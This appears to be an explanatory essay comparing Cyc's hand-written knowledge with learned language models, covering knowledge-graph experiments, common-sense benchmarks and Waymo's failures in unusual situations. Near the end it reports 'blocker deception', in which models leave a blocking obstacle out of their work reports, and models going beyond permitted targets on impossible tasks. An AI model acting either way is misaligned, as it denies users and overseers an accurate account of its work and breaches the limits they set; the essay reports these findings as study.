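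| Inference | Cyc draws new conclusions from a conversation and passes them to the language model |
| Explanation | Cyc finds a chain of reasons for a claim and gives the source of each step |

Rejecting falsehoods is close to what IBM's PIQUANT did with Cyc twenty years earlier. The paper reports one trial of translation, in which GPT-3, an early language model, was asked to put into CycL the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The result amazed the Cyc team at first, but closer inspection showed that it represented the date as touching the object, misnamed several relations, and omitted "you". Lenat and Marcus thought the output might still give Cyc a better starting point than the English sentence alone.

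They also describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used Cyc to explain statistical links between mutations in patients' DNA and their diseases. Many of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes behind each one, for example from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually made other predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the patients' records. This is a good way to use Cyc, because its explanations can be tested against data. But the project combined Cyc with a set of correlations, not a language model, and the paper doesn't report how many of the chains passed the test.

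Lenat and Marcus report no test comparing a language model with and without Cyc. Using Cyc for inference could also be harder than it sounds. In a footnote, Lenat says the team had turned off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row that reached it had timed out. Cyc had used the prover only for problems that none of its specialised engines could handle.

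### Feeding stored facts to a neural model

Researchers have run many such tests with collections simpler than Cyc. ConceptNet has over 21 million links between words and phrases, such as (dinner, AtLocation, restaurant). ATOMIC covers the causes and effects of people's actions, for instance that someone who compliments another person wants to be nice. In *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Francis and colleagues (2019) added both to a system based on BERT, an early language model. One of their test questions was where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, with a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York as the options.

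1. It looks for links between the words of the question and each option. For the bank, it finds that revolving doors are located at banks and that banks are related to security.
2. It writes each link as a rough sentence, such as "revolving door at location bank", and converts the sentence into a list of numbers.
3. An attention mechanism, which compares these numbers with those for the question and the option, gives the most weight to the facts that fit best and mixes them in.
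4. The model scores each option and picks the highest.

With ConceptNet, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the test that includes this question, rose from 64.1 to 67.3 per cent. But CommonsenseQA was itself built from ConceptNet. Its question writers were given a concept and three others linked to it, and wrote questions that only one of the three would answer. The system could therefore retrieve the same links the writers had used. On DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues from English-language exams, accuracy went from 69.8 to 69.6 per cent with ConceptNet.

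ATOMIC did little better. Retrieving facts from it raised the DREAM score by 0.3 points, and training BERT on it beforehand lowered the score by 11. Ma and colleagues conclude that outside knowledge helps only when it is the right type for the questions. This seriously limits its use as a cure for brittleness, because nobody can choose the right collection for unforeseen questions.

RoBERTa, a stronger language model, had less room to improve. *Improving Commonsense Question Answering by Graph-based Iterative Retrieval over Multiple Knowledge Sources* reports a 2020 ablation on CommonsenseQA in which adding ConceptNet raised the score by 2.3 points, adding text from Wikipedia raised it by 0.9, and adding both raised it by 3.2.

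*CAR* (2023) comes closer to testing the Breadth Hypothesis. It compares a model trained on ATOMIC with one trained on ATOMIC plus more general versions of its concepts, as "playing a game" is a more general version of "playing chess". The questions came from five tests, and the researchers divided them by how closely their wording resembled anything in ATOMIC. On several of the tests, the general concepts helped most with the questions least like ATOMIC. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have predicted this, but the comparison measures only the value of generalising ATOMIC, and a question with unfamiliar wording doesn't necessarily describe an unforeseen situation.

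### Replacing the facts with false ones

A higher score doesn't prove that a model uses the facts it receives. Raman, Chan and colleagues trained models with the real ConceptNet, froze them, and then corrupted every fact before the test (*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, 2020). The table gives the accuracy of one of their two BERT-based models; the other behaved similarly.

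| Version of ConceptNet | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (elementary science) |
|---|---|---|
| None (text model alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Concepts linked to the wrong partners | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to keep accuracy high | 55.5% | 67.7% |

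Raman and colleagues corrupted the facts in ConceptNet after training, and accuracy on OpenBookQA hardly changed. Suppose a model chooses "bank" because ConceptNet says that revolving doors are located at banks. If the entry is changed to say that revolving doors are the opposite of banks, the model loses that reason, and accuracy should fall to the level of the text model alone. Yet even with ten facts left in all of ConceptNet, the model kept 5.6 of the 6 points it had gained over the text model. The gain therefore can't have come from looking up true facts during the test. The extra network that processes the facts may have changed how the whole model learned, and the true facts may also have taught it something during training.

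On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple corruptions wiped out the whole gain, so the model depended on what ConceptNet contained, perhaps because the questions came from it. Only the trained program preserved part of the gain, 2.1 of 3.8 points. It replaced facts like "print is the opposite of handwritten" with statements like "print does not desire handwritten". But training had rewarded the program for keeping the model's answers correct, so it may have found false statements that worked as useful signals. Its success shows that a model can benefit from statements that make no sense to people, but not that true facts are useless.

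*GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) left the facts intact and simplified the processing. The best systems of the time passed ConceptNet's links through elaborate neural networks that supposedly reasoned over them. The paper replaced these networks with a counter, which gives each link a number between 0 and 1 based on the link's type and whether its ends come from the question or the answer. The counter then adds the sum of these numbers to the language model's own score.

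A simplified version for the revolving door uses invented weights of 0.5 for "located at", 0.8 for "related to" and 0.3 for "is a". Ma and colleagues retrieved two links for the bank and two for the department store, and one of the department store links oddly states that security is a department.

| Option | Links | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | located at, related to | 1.3 |
| Department store | located at, is a | 0.8 |
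| Library, mall or New York | located at | 0.5 each |

The counter picks the bank without any representation of doors, banks or security. On CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa alone scored 68.7 per cent. Adding the best elaborate network raised this to 73.4 per cent, while adding the counter instead raised it to 74.5 per cent with about a thousandth as many parameters.

ConceptNet clearly helped in this experiment by providing a measure of how strongly a question and an answer are associated, but associations are most reliable in typical situations. If a question concerned a bank that had just removed its revolving door, the counter would find the same links and give the same total, so the language model would have to detect the difference without its help. Ma and colleagues found that their models had the most difficulty with questions whose answers depend on opposites, and many of those questions contained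 negations.

*Commonsense for Generative Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (2018) provides evidence on the other side, from a system that answers questions about stories. As a control, the researchers gave the system random ConceptNet facts that belonged to other questions. Facts selected for the question being asked improved its answers significantly on every measure, so relevance mattered in that system.

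All these experiments used older models, mostly BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards. The experiments show that researchers have to test whether a model uses the facts it is given, but today's models may use them quite differently.

### Common sense that the model writes itself

Current language models already handle much of what ConceptNet was meant to supply. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), several leading models did very well on rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", without a knowledge base, but results varied considerably between models. Among those that scored above 75 per cent, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average.

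In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) had two models write the missing knowledge themselves. Given a pair of sentences, a model had to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Before deciding on "a woman with a very big grin" and "the woman has been shot", it might write that people who have been shot don't usually grin. The researchers used 2,000 pairs based on photo captions and 2,000 from an adversarial set, which people had written to defeat earlier models.

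| Model | Pairs | Without the added knowledge | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Captions | 76.8% | 79.2% | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Adversarial | 68.6% | 66.8% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Captions | 69.5% | 65.9% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Adversarial | 63.3% | 63.8% | +0.6 |

Subtracting the change on the captions from the change on the harder pairs gives the benefit specific to those pairs, which is about −4.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and about +4.2 for Llama. Llama's figure is positive mainly because the added knowledge made Llama worse on the captions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the added knowledge, because only the prompt without it asked for a short explanation.

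The added knowledge made gpt-oss-120b much less cautious. On adversarial pairs where the correct answer was the cautious one, "neither", its accuracy fell from 76 to 43 per cent. In one example from the captions, a model wrote that mothers typically help their children, then concluded that a woman helping a girl with an experiment must be her mother. The statement is a good default rule, but it led to an error because the model treated a typical case as a certain one. Cyc goes wrong in the same way when an exception is missing.

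Jayaweera and colleagues obtained larger gains, of 3.9 to 8.5 points, by using a piece of knowledge only when another language model, which was given the correct answers, classified it as helpful. The result is therefore an estimate of what a very good filter might achieve, and the researchers acknowledge that real systems have no such signal.

### Language models that write logic programs

A language model can also hand the reasoning over to a logic program. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used answer set programming, a formal language that can express defaults directly:

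flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

This means that X flies if X is a bird and the program can't show that X is a penguin. If someone later adds that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws the conclusion that Tweety flies. The language model reads a problem in English and writes such a program. A solver runs it, and the model either accepts the answer or rewrites the program and tries again. Nobody writes knowledge about the particular problem by hand.

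Ishay and Lee tested five models, four of them from 2025 and one from late 2024. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Problems | Model alone | Model with logic program |
|---|---|---|
| Large grid puzzles | 65% | 89% |
| A harder set of grid puzzles | 24% | 71% |
| Sudoku with unconventional rules | 8% | 60% |
| Defaults and exceptions: what must be true | 59% | 91% |
| Defaults and exceptions: what could be true | 53% | 81% |
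| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 85% | 82% |

The solver raised scores by 23 points on the large grid puzzles and 47 on the harder set. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of the largest puzzles alone and all of them with the solver. Without the solver, the models also wrote less once the puzzles grew beyond a certain size. The solver made the models more robust by preventing a sudden collapse in performance, but it did not help with conflicting rules, which the models already handled well.

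These problems contain all the information needed to solve them, so the results are evidence for explicit reasoning but provide little evidence about common-sense knowledge. MYCIN's cholera case would test that knowledge, because the prescription was wrong due to something nobody had mentioned. The improvement also depended on a short guide to the programming language. On a block-stacking task with disguised wording, the models averaged 64 per cent alone, 73 per cent with logic programs and the guide, and 53 per cent with logic programs but no guide.

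Writing programs that run is no longer the main difficulty. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), every program a leading model wrote was free of syntax errors. The programs that still failed gave either a wrong answer to a question or no answer, which is the safer failure.

Exceptions to default rules are still hard to evaluate, and even harder to write. *ABD* (2026) gives a model some default rules and several small artificial worlds in which the rules fail, and asks for one exception rule that accounts for the failures in all of them. A solver then checks the rule. A model could pass this check by declaring everything an exception, but that would make the defaults useless, so the test looks for rules that are compact as well as correct.

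None of these recent experiments used Cyc or any other large store of human-written common sense, so they don't show whether such a store would help a current model handle situations its developers hadn't foreseen.

### The 2025 proposal for a new knowledge resource

Chaudhri and colleagues begin their proposal by quoting Lenat's question, "Is Cyc necessary?" They don't answer it directly, but the more than 50 researchers at their workshop overwhelmingly agreed that AI sorely needs a carefully checked knowledge resource. The proposal's two main examples of where it would help are robots, whose developers now write world knowledge from scratch for each project, and programs that detect false claims.

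They also think that ConceptNet's links are too simple to express general knowledge well, and that Cyc's restricted licence has kept a community from forming around it. The new resource would be open to anyone, and a non-profit foundation would create or manage it. Programmers could install a module of knowledge as easily as a software library. Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds, and different groups could use different formal languages.

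Language models would be among the first systems to use the resource and would also help build it by drafting formal statements for people to check. This could greatly reduce the labour that made Cyc so expensive. However, people would still have to notice what the drafts leave out, and missing exceptions are harder to spot than false statements.

The case for the resource rests mostly on the judgement of people who work on formal knowledge. The paper mentions that combining a language model with a formal theory of physical processes substantially improved the model's performance in one experiment, but it gives no figures. It recommends measuring whether adding the knowledge improves a system's results on a set of tasks, which would provide some of the missing evidence. Chaudhri and colleagues also want benchmarks to examine the individual pieces of knowledge behind each answer. Such a benchmark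 could have identified the models that kept their OpenBookQA scores after Raman and colleagues deleted nearly all of their facts.

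## How learned models behave outside their training conditions

Whether a current model would gain anything from a knowledge base like Cyc depends partly on how well it copes with unfamiliar situations without one. Older common-sense tests no longer reveal much about this. *BrainBench* (2026), a newer set of questions, reports that leading models have come close to human scores on most of the established tests, a group that includes CommonsenseQA. Researchers have therefore looked for questions and situations that developers are less likely to have prepared their models for.

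### Hard tests that models have nearly solved

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions. Its makers meant them to be fairly easy for people and difficult for language models. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times and its scores are averaged. The table combines an earlier SimpleBench leaderboard with figures from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

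| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google, 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic, 2026) | 81.9% |
| People | 83.7% |

Claude Fable's score and the human score differ by about four questions. This is effectively a tie, because the human score comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. This shows that at least the best trained models no longer generally fail outside their training data. They still fail on some questions that most people find easy, and a single average score can hide these failures.

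### Easy questions asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures with 136 elementary questions and three variants of each. A variant might rename the people in a question, reorder its clauses or change the layout of a picture, but it tests the same skill. In one question, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it were given each of the four versions four times.

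The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right. They got all sixteen tries right in 80.5 to 92.4 per cent of question families, averaging 85.8 per cent. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the leader. At the low end, one model got all sixteen right in only 18.6 per cent of families.

Some drop is inevitable, because sixteen tries offer more chances to fail than one. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen right in

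0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61 per cent

of families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in a small number of families. Most of the wrong answers, 73 per cent across all 18 models tested, involved visual perception, where extra time for reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

People got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right on a single try, less than the best models did. Neither figure represents everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. Human accuracy was 80.3 per cent before they removed the questions people found hard. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) similarly argues that researchers in an earlier comparison had overestimated people's performance and underestimated the models'.

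### The car wash question

In early 2026, a question spread widely online that asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times through a service run by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

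| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Most of the wrong answers gave sensible reasons for walking a short distance, such as saving fuel. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while the much newer GPT-5.2 was wrong every time. Among 10,000 people asked the same question, only 71.5 per cent chose to drive.

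In a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. These models are all older than today's leading models. Testing the newer ones on the same question would prove little, because people have discussed it so much that a model could have learned the answer from its training data.

The question is more useful for finding out why models fail. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried several additions to the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times.

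| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Facts about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering | 85% |
| Both | 95% |

Giving the model the car's location helped much less than making it state what the user wanted to achieve. This result counts against connecting a language model to Cyc, which would mainly supply more facts. The result also fits Brachman and Levesque's view that having common-sense knowledge is different from using it.

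The remedy worked far less well inside long prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment with the next version of the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the instruction was placed inside two long prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with the first and 6 of 20 with the second. In 7 of the trials with the second prompt, the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but it recommended driving in only 2 of those 7.

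### Errands that cannot work

Measuring how common this kind of failure is takes many questions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, charging an electric car at a petrol pump, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request also contains prices, distances or times that can prompt the model to start calculating. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan.

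The table gives results for five of the 12 models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed the problem but helped anyway | Helped anyway, as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

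Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went along with the request 86 per cent of the time after recognising the trap. This figure is higher than the one in the table because it excludes cases in which the model noticed the problem and refused.

These failure rates come only from requests that had made a strong model fail, so they don't represent ordinary use. Whenever that model detected the problem hidden in a request, a program rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The better models failed less often, so stronger models released since would probably do better too.

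The models avoided the trap less often as requests contained more irrelevant numbers, so average performance declined gradually. The individual failures were still sudden, since each was a complete plan for something impossible.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Over 90 per cent of the answers were correct. In the 2016 search experiments, Cyc also often had the knowledge it needed but ran out of time before finding it, whereas the language models retrieved theirs and still gave a bad answer.

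### Detours in Manhattan

A model's knowledge of a street map is easier to check than its knowledge of the everyday situations tested so far, because nobody has written down all the rules of those situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north, north". They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The models never saw the real map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

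By the usual measure, the models learned the streets very well. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's predictions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect Four to explain how a model can make legal moves without understanding the situation. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will have a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A better test compares longer sequences. For example, two routes should allow the same continuations if, and only if, they end at the same street corner.

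The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn there was some chance that the model would have to take a different legal street and continue from there. The results are for a model trained on shortest routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Rides completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 99% |
| 1% | about 69% |
| 10% | about 8% |

A 1 per cent chance sounds tiny, but it applies at every turn. On a ride with 35 turns, the chance of having no detour is

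0.99³⁵ ≈ 70 per cent

which is close to the share of rides the model completed. If the rides were about that long, a single detour was usually enough to ruin one. The share of completed rides falls steadily as detours become more frequent, but an individual ride goes from nearly perfect to lost in one move. Ordinary navigation software, which combines a hand-checked map with a search program, can simply find a new route from wherever the car is.

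*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a much better result on a version of the same test. Across 10,000 rides, each turn had a 75 per cent chance of a detour, which was always the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model still reached the destination on 63.6 per cent of rides. It produced an impossible turn on 25.6 per cent and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7 per cent.

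The 2024 result therefore doesn't show that transformers in general can't cope with detours. Training data may matter, since a model trained only on shortest routes has little practice at being off those routes. The later test also helped the model somewhat, because every detour had to leave the destination reachable within a 100-move limit. As the limit approached, the permitted detours led back towards the destination.

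The later paper also examined the model's internal record of the taxi's position. The record was weaker on less likely routes, but no single forced move caused a distinct drop, so the decline was gradual, at least inside this model. Correcting the record helped the model to recover. Even so, about one ride in ten ended in the wrong place.

### Impossible events on video

*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether models that learn from video have learned four rules that children learn early: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another. It shows a model computer-generated scenes of possible and impossible events.

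Researchers can't ask a video model what it expected, so many tests of this kind measure its surprise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) traces the method to experiments with babies, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. For a video model, surprise is usually the difference between the prediction and what the video then shows:

surprise = ‖ predicted frame − actual frame ‖

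Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a box, which is then lifted. A model that has learned that hidden objects continue to exist should produce a low surprise score if the ball is there, perhaps 0.2, and a high one if it has vanished, perhaps 0.9. A model that has learned only what balls and boxes look like might produce 0.4 in both cases, so it could pick out the impossible video only by chance.

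Most models in *IntPhys 2* scored at that level, about 50 per cent, while people were nearly perfect. The tests date from 2025, so they don't cover the systems of 2026. The result still casts doubt on how much of LeCun's proposed common sense those models had learned by watching. It also weakens one hope for graceful degradation, because if a model's surprise doesn't rise when a ball vanishes, it can't serve as a warning that something is wrong.

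Models that generate video have a related weakness. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) concludes that they have learned regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as objects generally falling downwards, but that nothing in them enforces physical laws. These regularities are enough for typical scenes, but in an unusual scene a model may wrongly predict the typical outcome, and the video can look just as convincing. As one remedy, the survey considers building explicit physical knowledge into the models or combining them with simulation engines. Either would bring back some hand-written knowledge, though as equations rather than statements about everyday life.

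### Whether models know when they are out of their depth

A test of whether models know their limits has to count refusals separately from errors. SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions from Google, has three marks: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes two ways to turn them into a score. Epoch AI reports the share of all questions that a model gets right. Google combines that share with the share of attempted questions the model gets right, using an average that is pulled towards the lower of the two:

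score = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

where A is the first share and B the second. The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Epoch AI's score | Google's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Sometimes declines | 68 | 7 | 25 | 68% | 78% |

The first model makes more than four times as many errors but scores better on the simpler measure. Epoch AI prefers that measure because it is easier to interpret, which is reasonable for tracking models' knowledge but not for judging how well they detect the limits of that knowledge.

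Asking the same question several times is another way to estimate a model's confidence. If the answers differ, its confidence is presumably low, and it could decline to answer. In the car wash test, this would have flagged 15 of the 48 models that weren't right every time, because they gave a mixture of answers. The other 33 recommended walking all ten times, so this method would have rated them as highly confident in a wrong answer.

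The errands that can't work also show that a model may recognise a problem and not act on it. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it doesn't cover this failure. GLM-5.1 detected a problem in a large share of cases but usually produced a plan anyway. For a user who wants to know whether the plan will work, a warning followed by detailed instructions is a poor substitute for a refusal. Wu and colleagues found that two of the models avoided many more traps when told to check first whether a task was feasible.

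Models that carry out long tasks can also omit failures from their reports. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November 2026 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a separate section and calls it "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

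Suppose someone asks a model to summarise five contracts, and one of the files won't open. A useful response would summarise four and say that the fifth is missing. If the model delivers a polished summary without mentioning the gap, the user has no reason to look for one. Unlike MYCIN with the cholera patient, the model has probably detected the limit but has not reported it.

Other behaviour on very difficult or impossible tasks has improved a great deal. OpenAI tested whether models given such tasks go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Staying within permissions is part of failing safely, but a model that does so can still give a wrong answer or leave an obstacle out of its report.

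### Wrong answers compared with silence

These experiments suggest that learned models and Cyc usually fail differently, but none of them included Cyc, so they can't show which approach fails more often. When Cyc lacks a fact or can't find a proof in time, it usually gives no answer, as with many of the hard questions in the 2016 search experiments. A language model nearly always answers, and the best models answer easy questions correctly far more often than Cyc answered those hard ones.

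At the earlier invented prices of 100 for an error and 5 for an abstention, a model that always answers and is wrong 2 per cent of the time costs

0.02 × 100 = 2 per case

A system that is never wrong but gives no answer in 40 per cent of cases costs the same:

0.40 × 5 = 2 per case

With these penalties, a system could leave questions unanswered very often and still match an excellent model. But the penalty of 5 for not answering assumes that a person can take over promptly. If the system searches for ten minutes before giving up, or if nobody is available, the penalty should be much higher. Most people would also stop using a program that failed to answer two questions in five.

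Cyc sometimes gives no answer when it fails, but if a fact or exception is missing, as in the story of the melted statue, it can be as confidently wrong as a language model. Unlike a language model, it can show the steps that led to its conclusion, so an engineer can see which rule needs an exception.

A language model's stated reasons are a less reliable guide to its errors. In its first trial, Sonar, one of the models in the car wash test, produced the argument that walking burns calories, that producing food causes pollution, and that driving is therefore better. In the next ten trials it produced the same argument but recommended walking.

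## Driverless cars in rare and dangerous situations

The record of driverless cars shows how trained models handle unusual situations when a mistake could kill somebody. It can't show whether Cyc's knowledge would work better than a trained model on the road, because Cyc has never driven a car. American regulators publish manufacturers' recall reports, which often explain how a failure happened. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas.

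### Prediction, constraints and fallbacks

A Waymo car combines several ways of deciding what to do.

1. Trained models identify what is around the car and predict what other road users will do.
2. Constraints and priorities limit how the car responds. For example, it treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and maps and weather limits keep it off some roads altogether.
3. If the software is still unsure, it sends a question to a person in a remote office. The remote operator gives advice but does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).
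4. The car can stop, either while it waits for a reply or because it can't continue.

The last two must provide most of the graceful degradation. A trained model's predictions may get worse gradually as a scene becomes stranger, but this protects people only if the car responds to uncertain predictions by slowing down, asking for help or stopping.

Engineers call the safe state at the end of this process a minimal risk condition. A car parked at a quiet kerb has clearly reached one. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as a vehicle that can handle its own failures.

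### The safety record

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. For 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, the company calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the reduction as 82 per cent. Together the two figures imply

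human drivers: 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026 injury crashes

Waymo: 1,026 − 841 = 185 injury crashes

or about 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

The human figure is an estimate, so the result depends on how well the benchmark matches the places and conditions in which Waymo drives. However, only a large error in the benchmark would reverse the conclusion. If human drivers would have had only half as many injury crashes as the benchmark estimates, Waymo's reduction would still be 64 per cent.

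An independent study of about 50 million miles also favoured Waymo, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless vehicles than for human drivers.

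Driverless cars were Brachman and Levesque's main example of trained systems with no common sense to fall back on. On average, these cars have not been more dangerous than human drivers, but they did badly in the incidents below.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). At some intersections, though, the cars first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that they were making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests formed a backlog,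 and cars stood at intersections waiting for replies.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A calculation shows how a fallback like this can collapse. Suppose 800 cars share 70 assistants, who can each answer one request a minute. The other numbers are invented.

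| Average driving time between requests | Replies per minute | Cars moving | Cars stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 38 | 762 | 38 |
| 8 minutes | 70 (the maximum) | 560 | 240 |

In the first row, the assistants can keep up, and a car stops for only a minute. In the second, they can't answer more than 70 requests a minute, so only 70 × 8 = 560 cars can be moving at any time. Although the cars request help two and a half times as often as in the first row, more than six times as many are stationary. The real situation was probably worse, because the assistants also had other cities to deal with and some stationary cars were blocking others, as Smith noticed in pictures from that day.

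At least three of the stopped Waymo cars obstructed the emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

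Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert interviewed by Fortune (2025), thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure". His view is fair for the individual cars, since each one sensibly checked before it crossed. But the service as a whole was brittle, and tests of one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem.

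Waymo's fix was to give the cars more information. The company can now message the whole fleet during a regional power cut, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without asking for help (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the bottleneck, but also a safety check. The fix depends on someone recognising the power cut and on the message reaching the cars. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help.

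### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be getting on or off. Waymo's cars stopped, or at least slowed down, but some then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 a software release changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on.

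Keeping out of a bus's way is a good default, but it needs an exception for a bus that is picking up children. A missing or weak exception causes the same kind of error in Cyc. In this case, however, the features were in place before the release and had not caused this behaviour. The problem appeared when engineers changed another part of the system, much as additions to Cyc could break previously correct answers.

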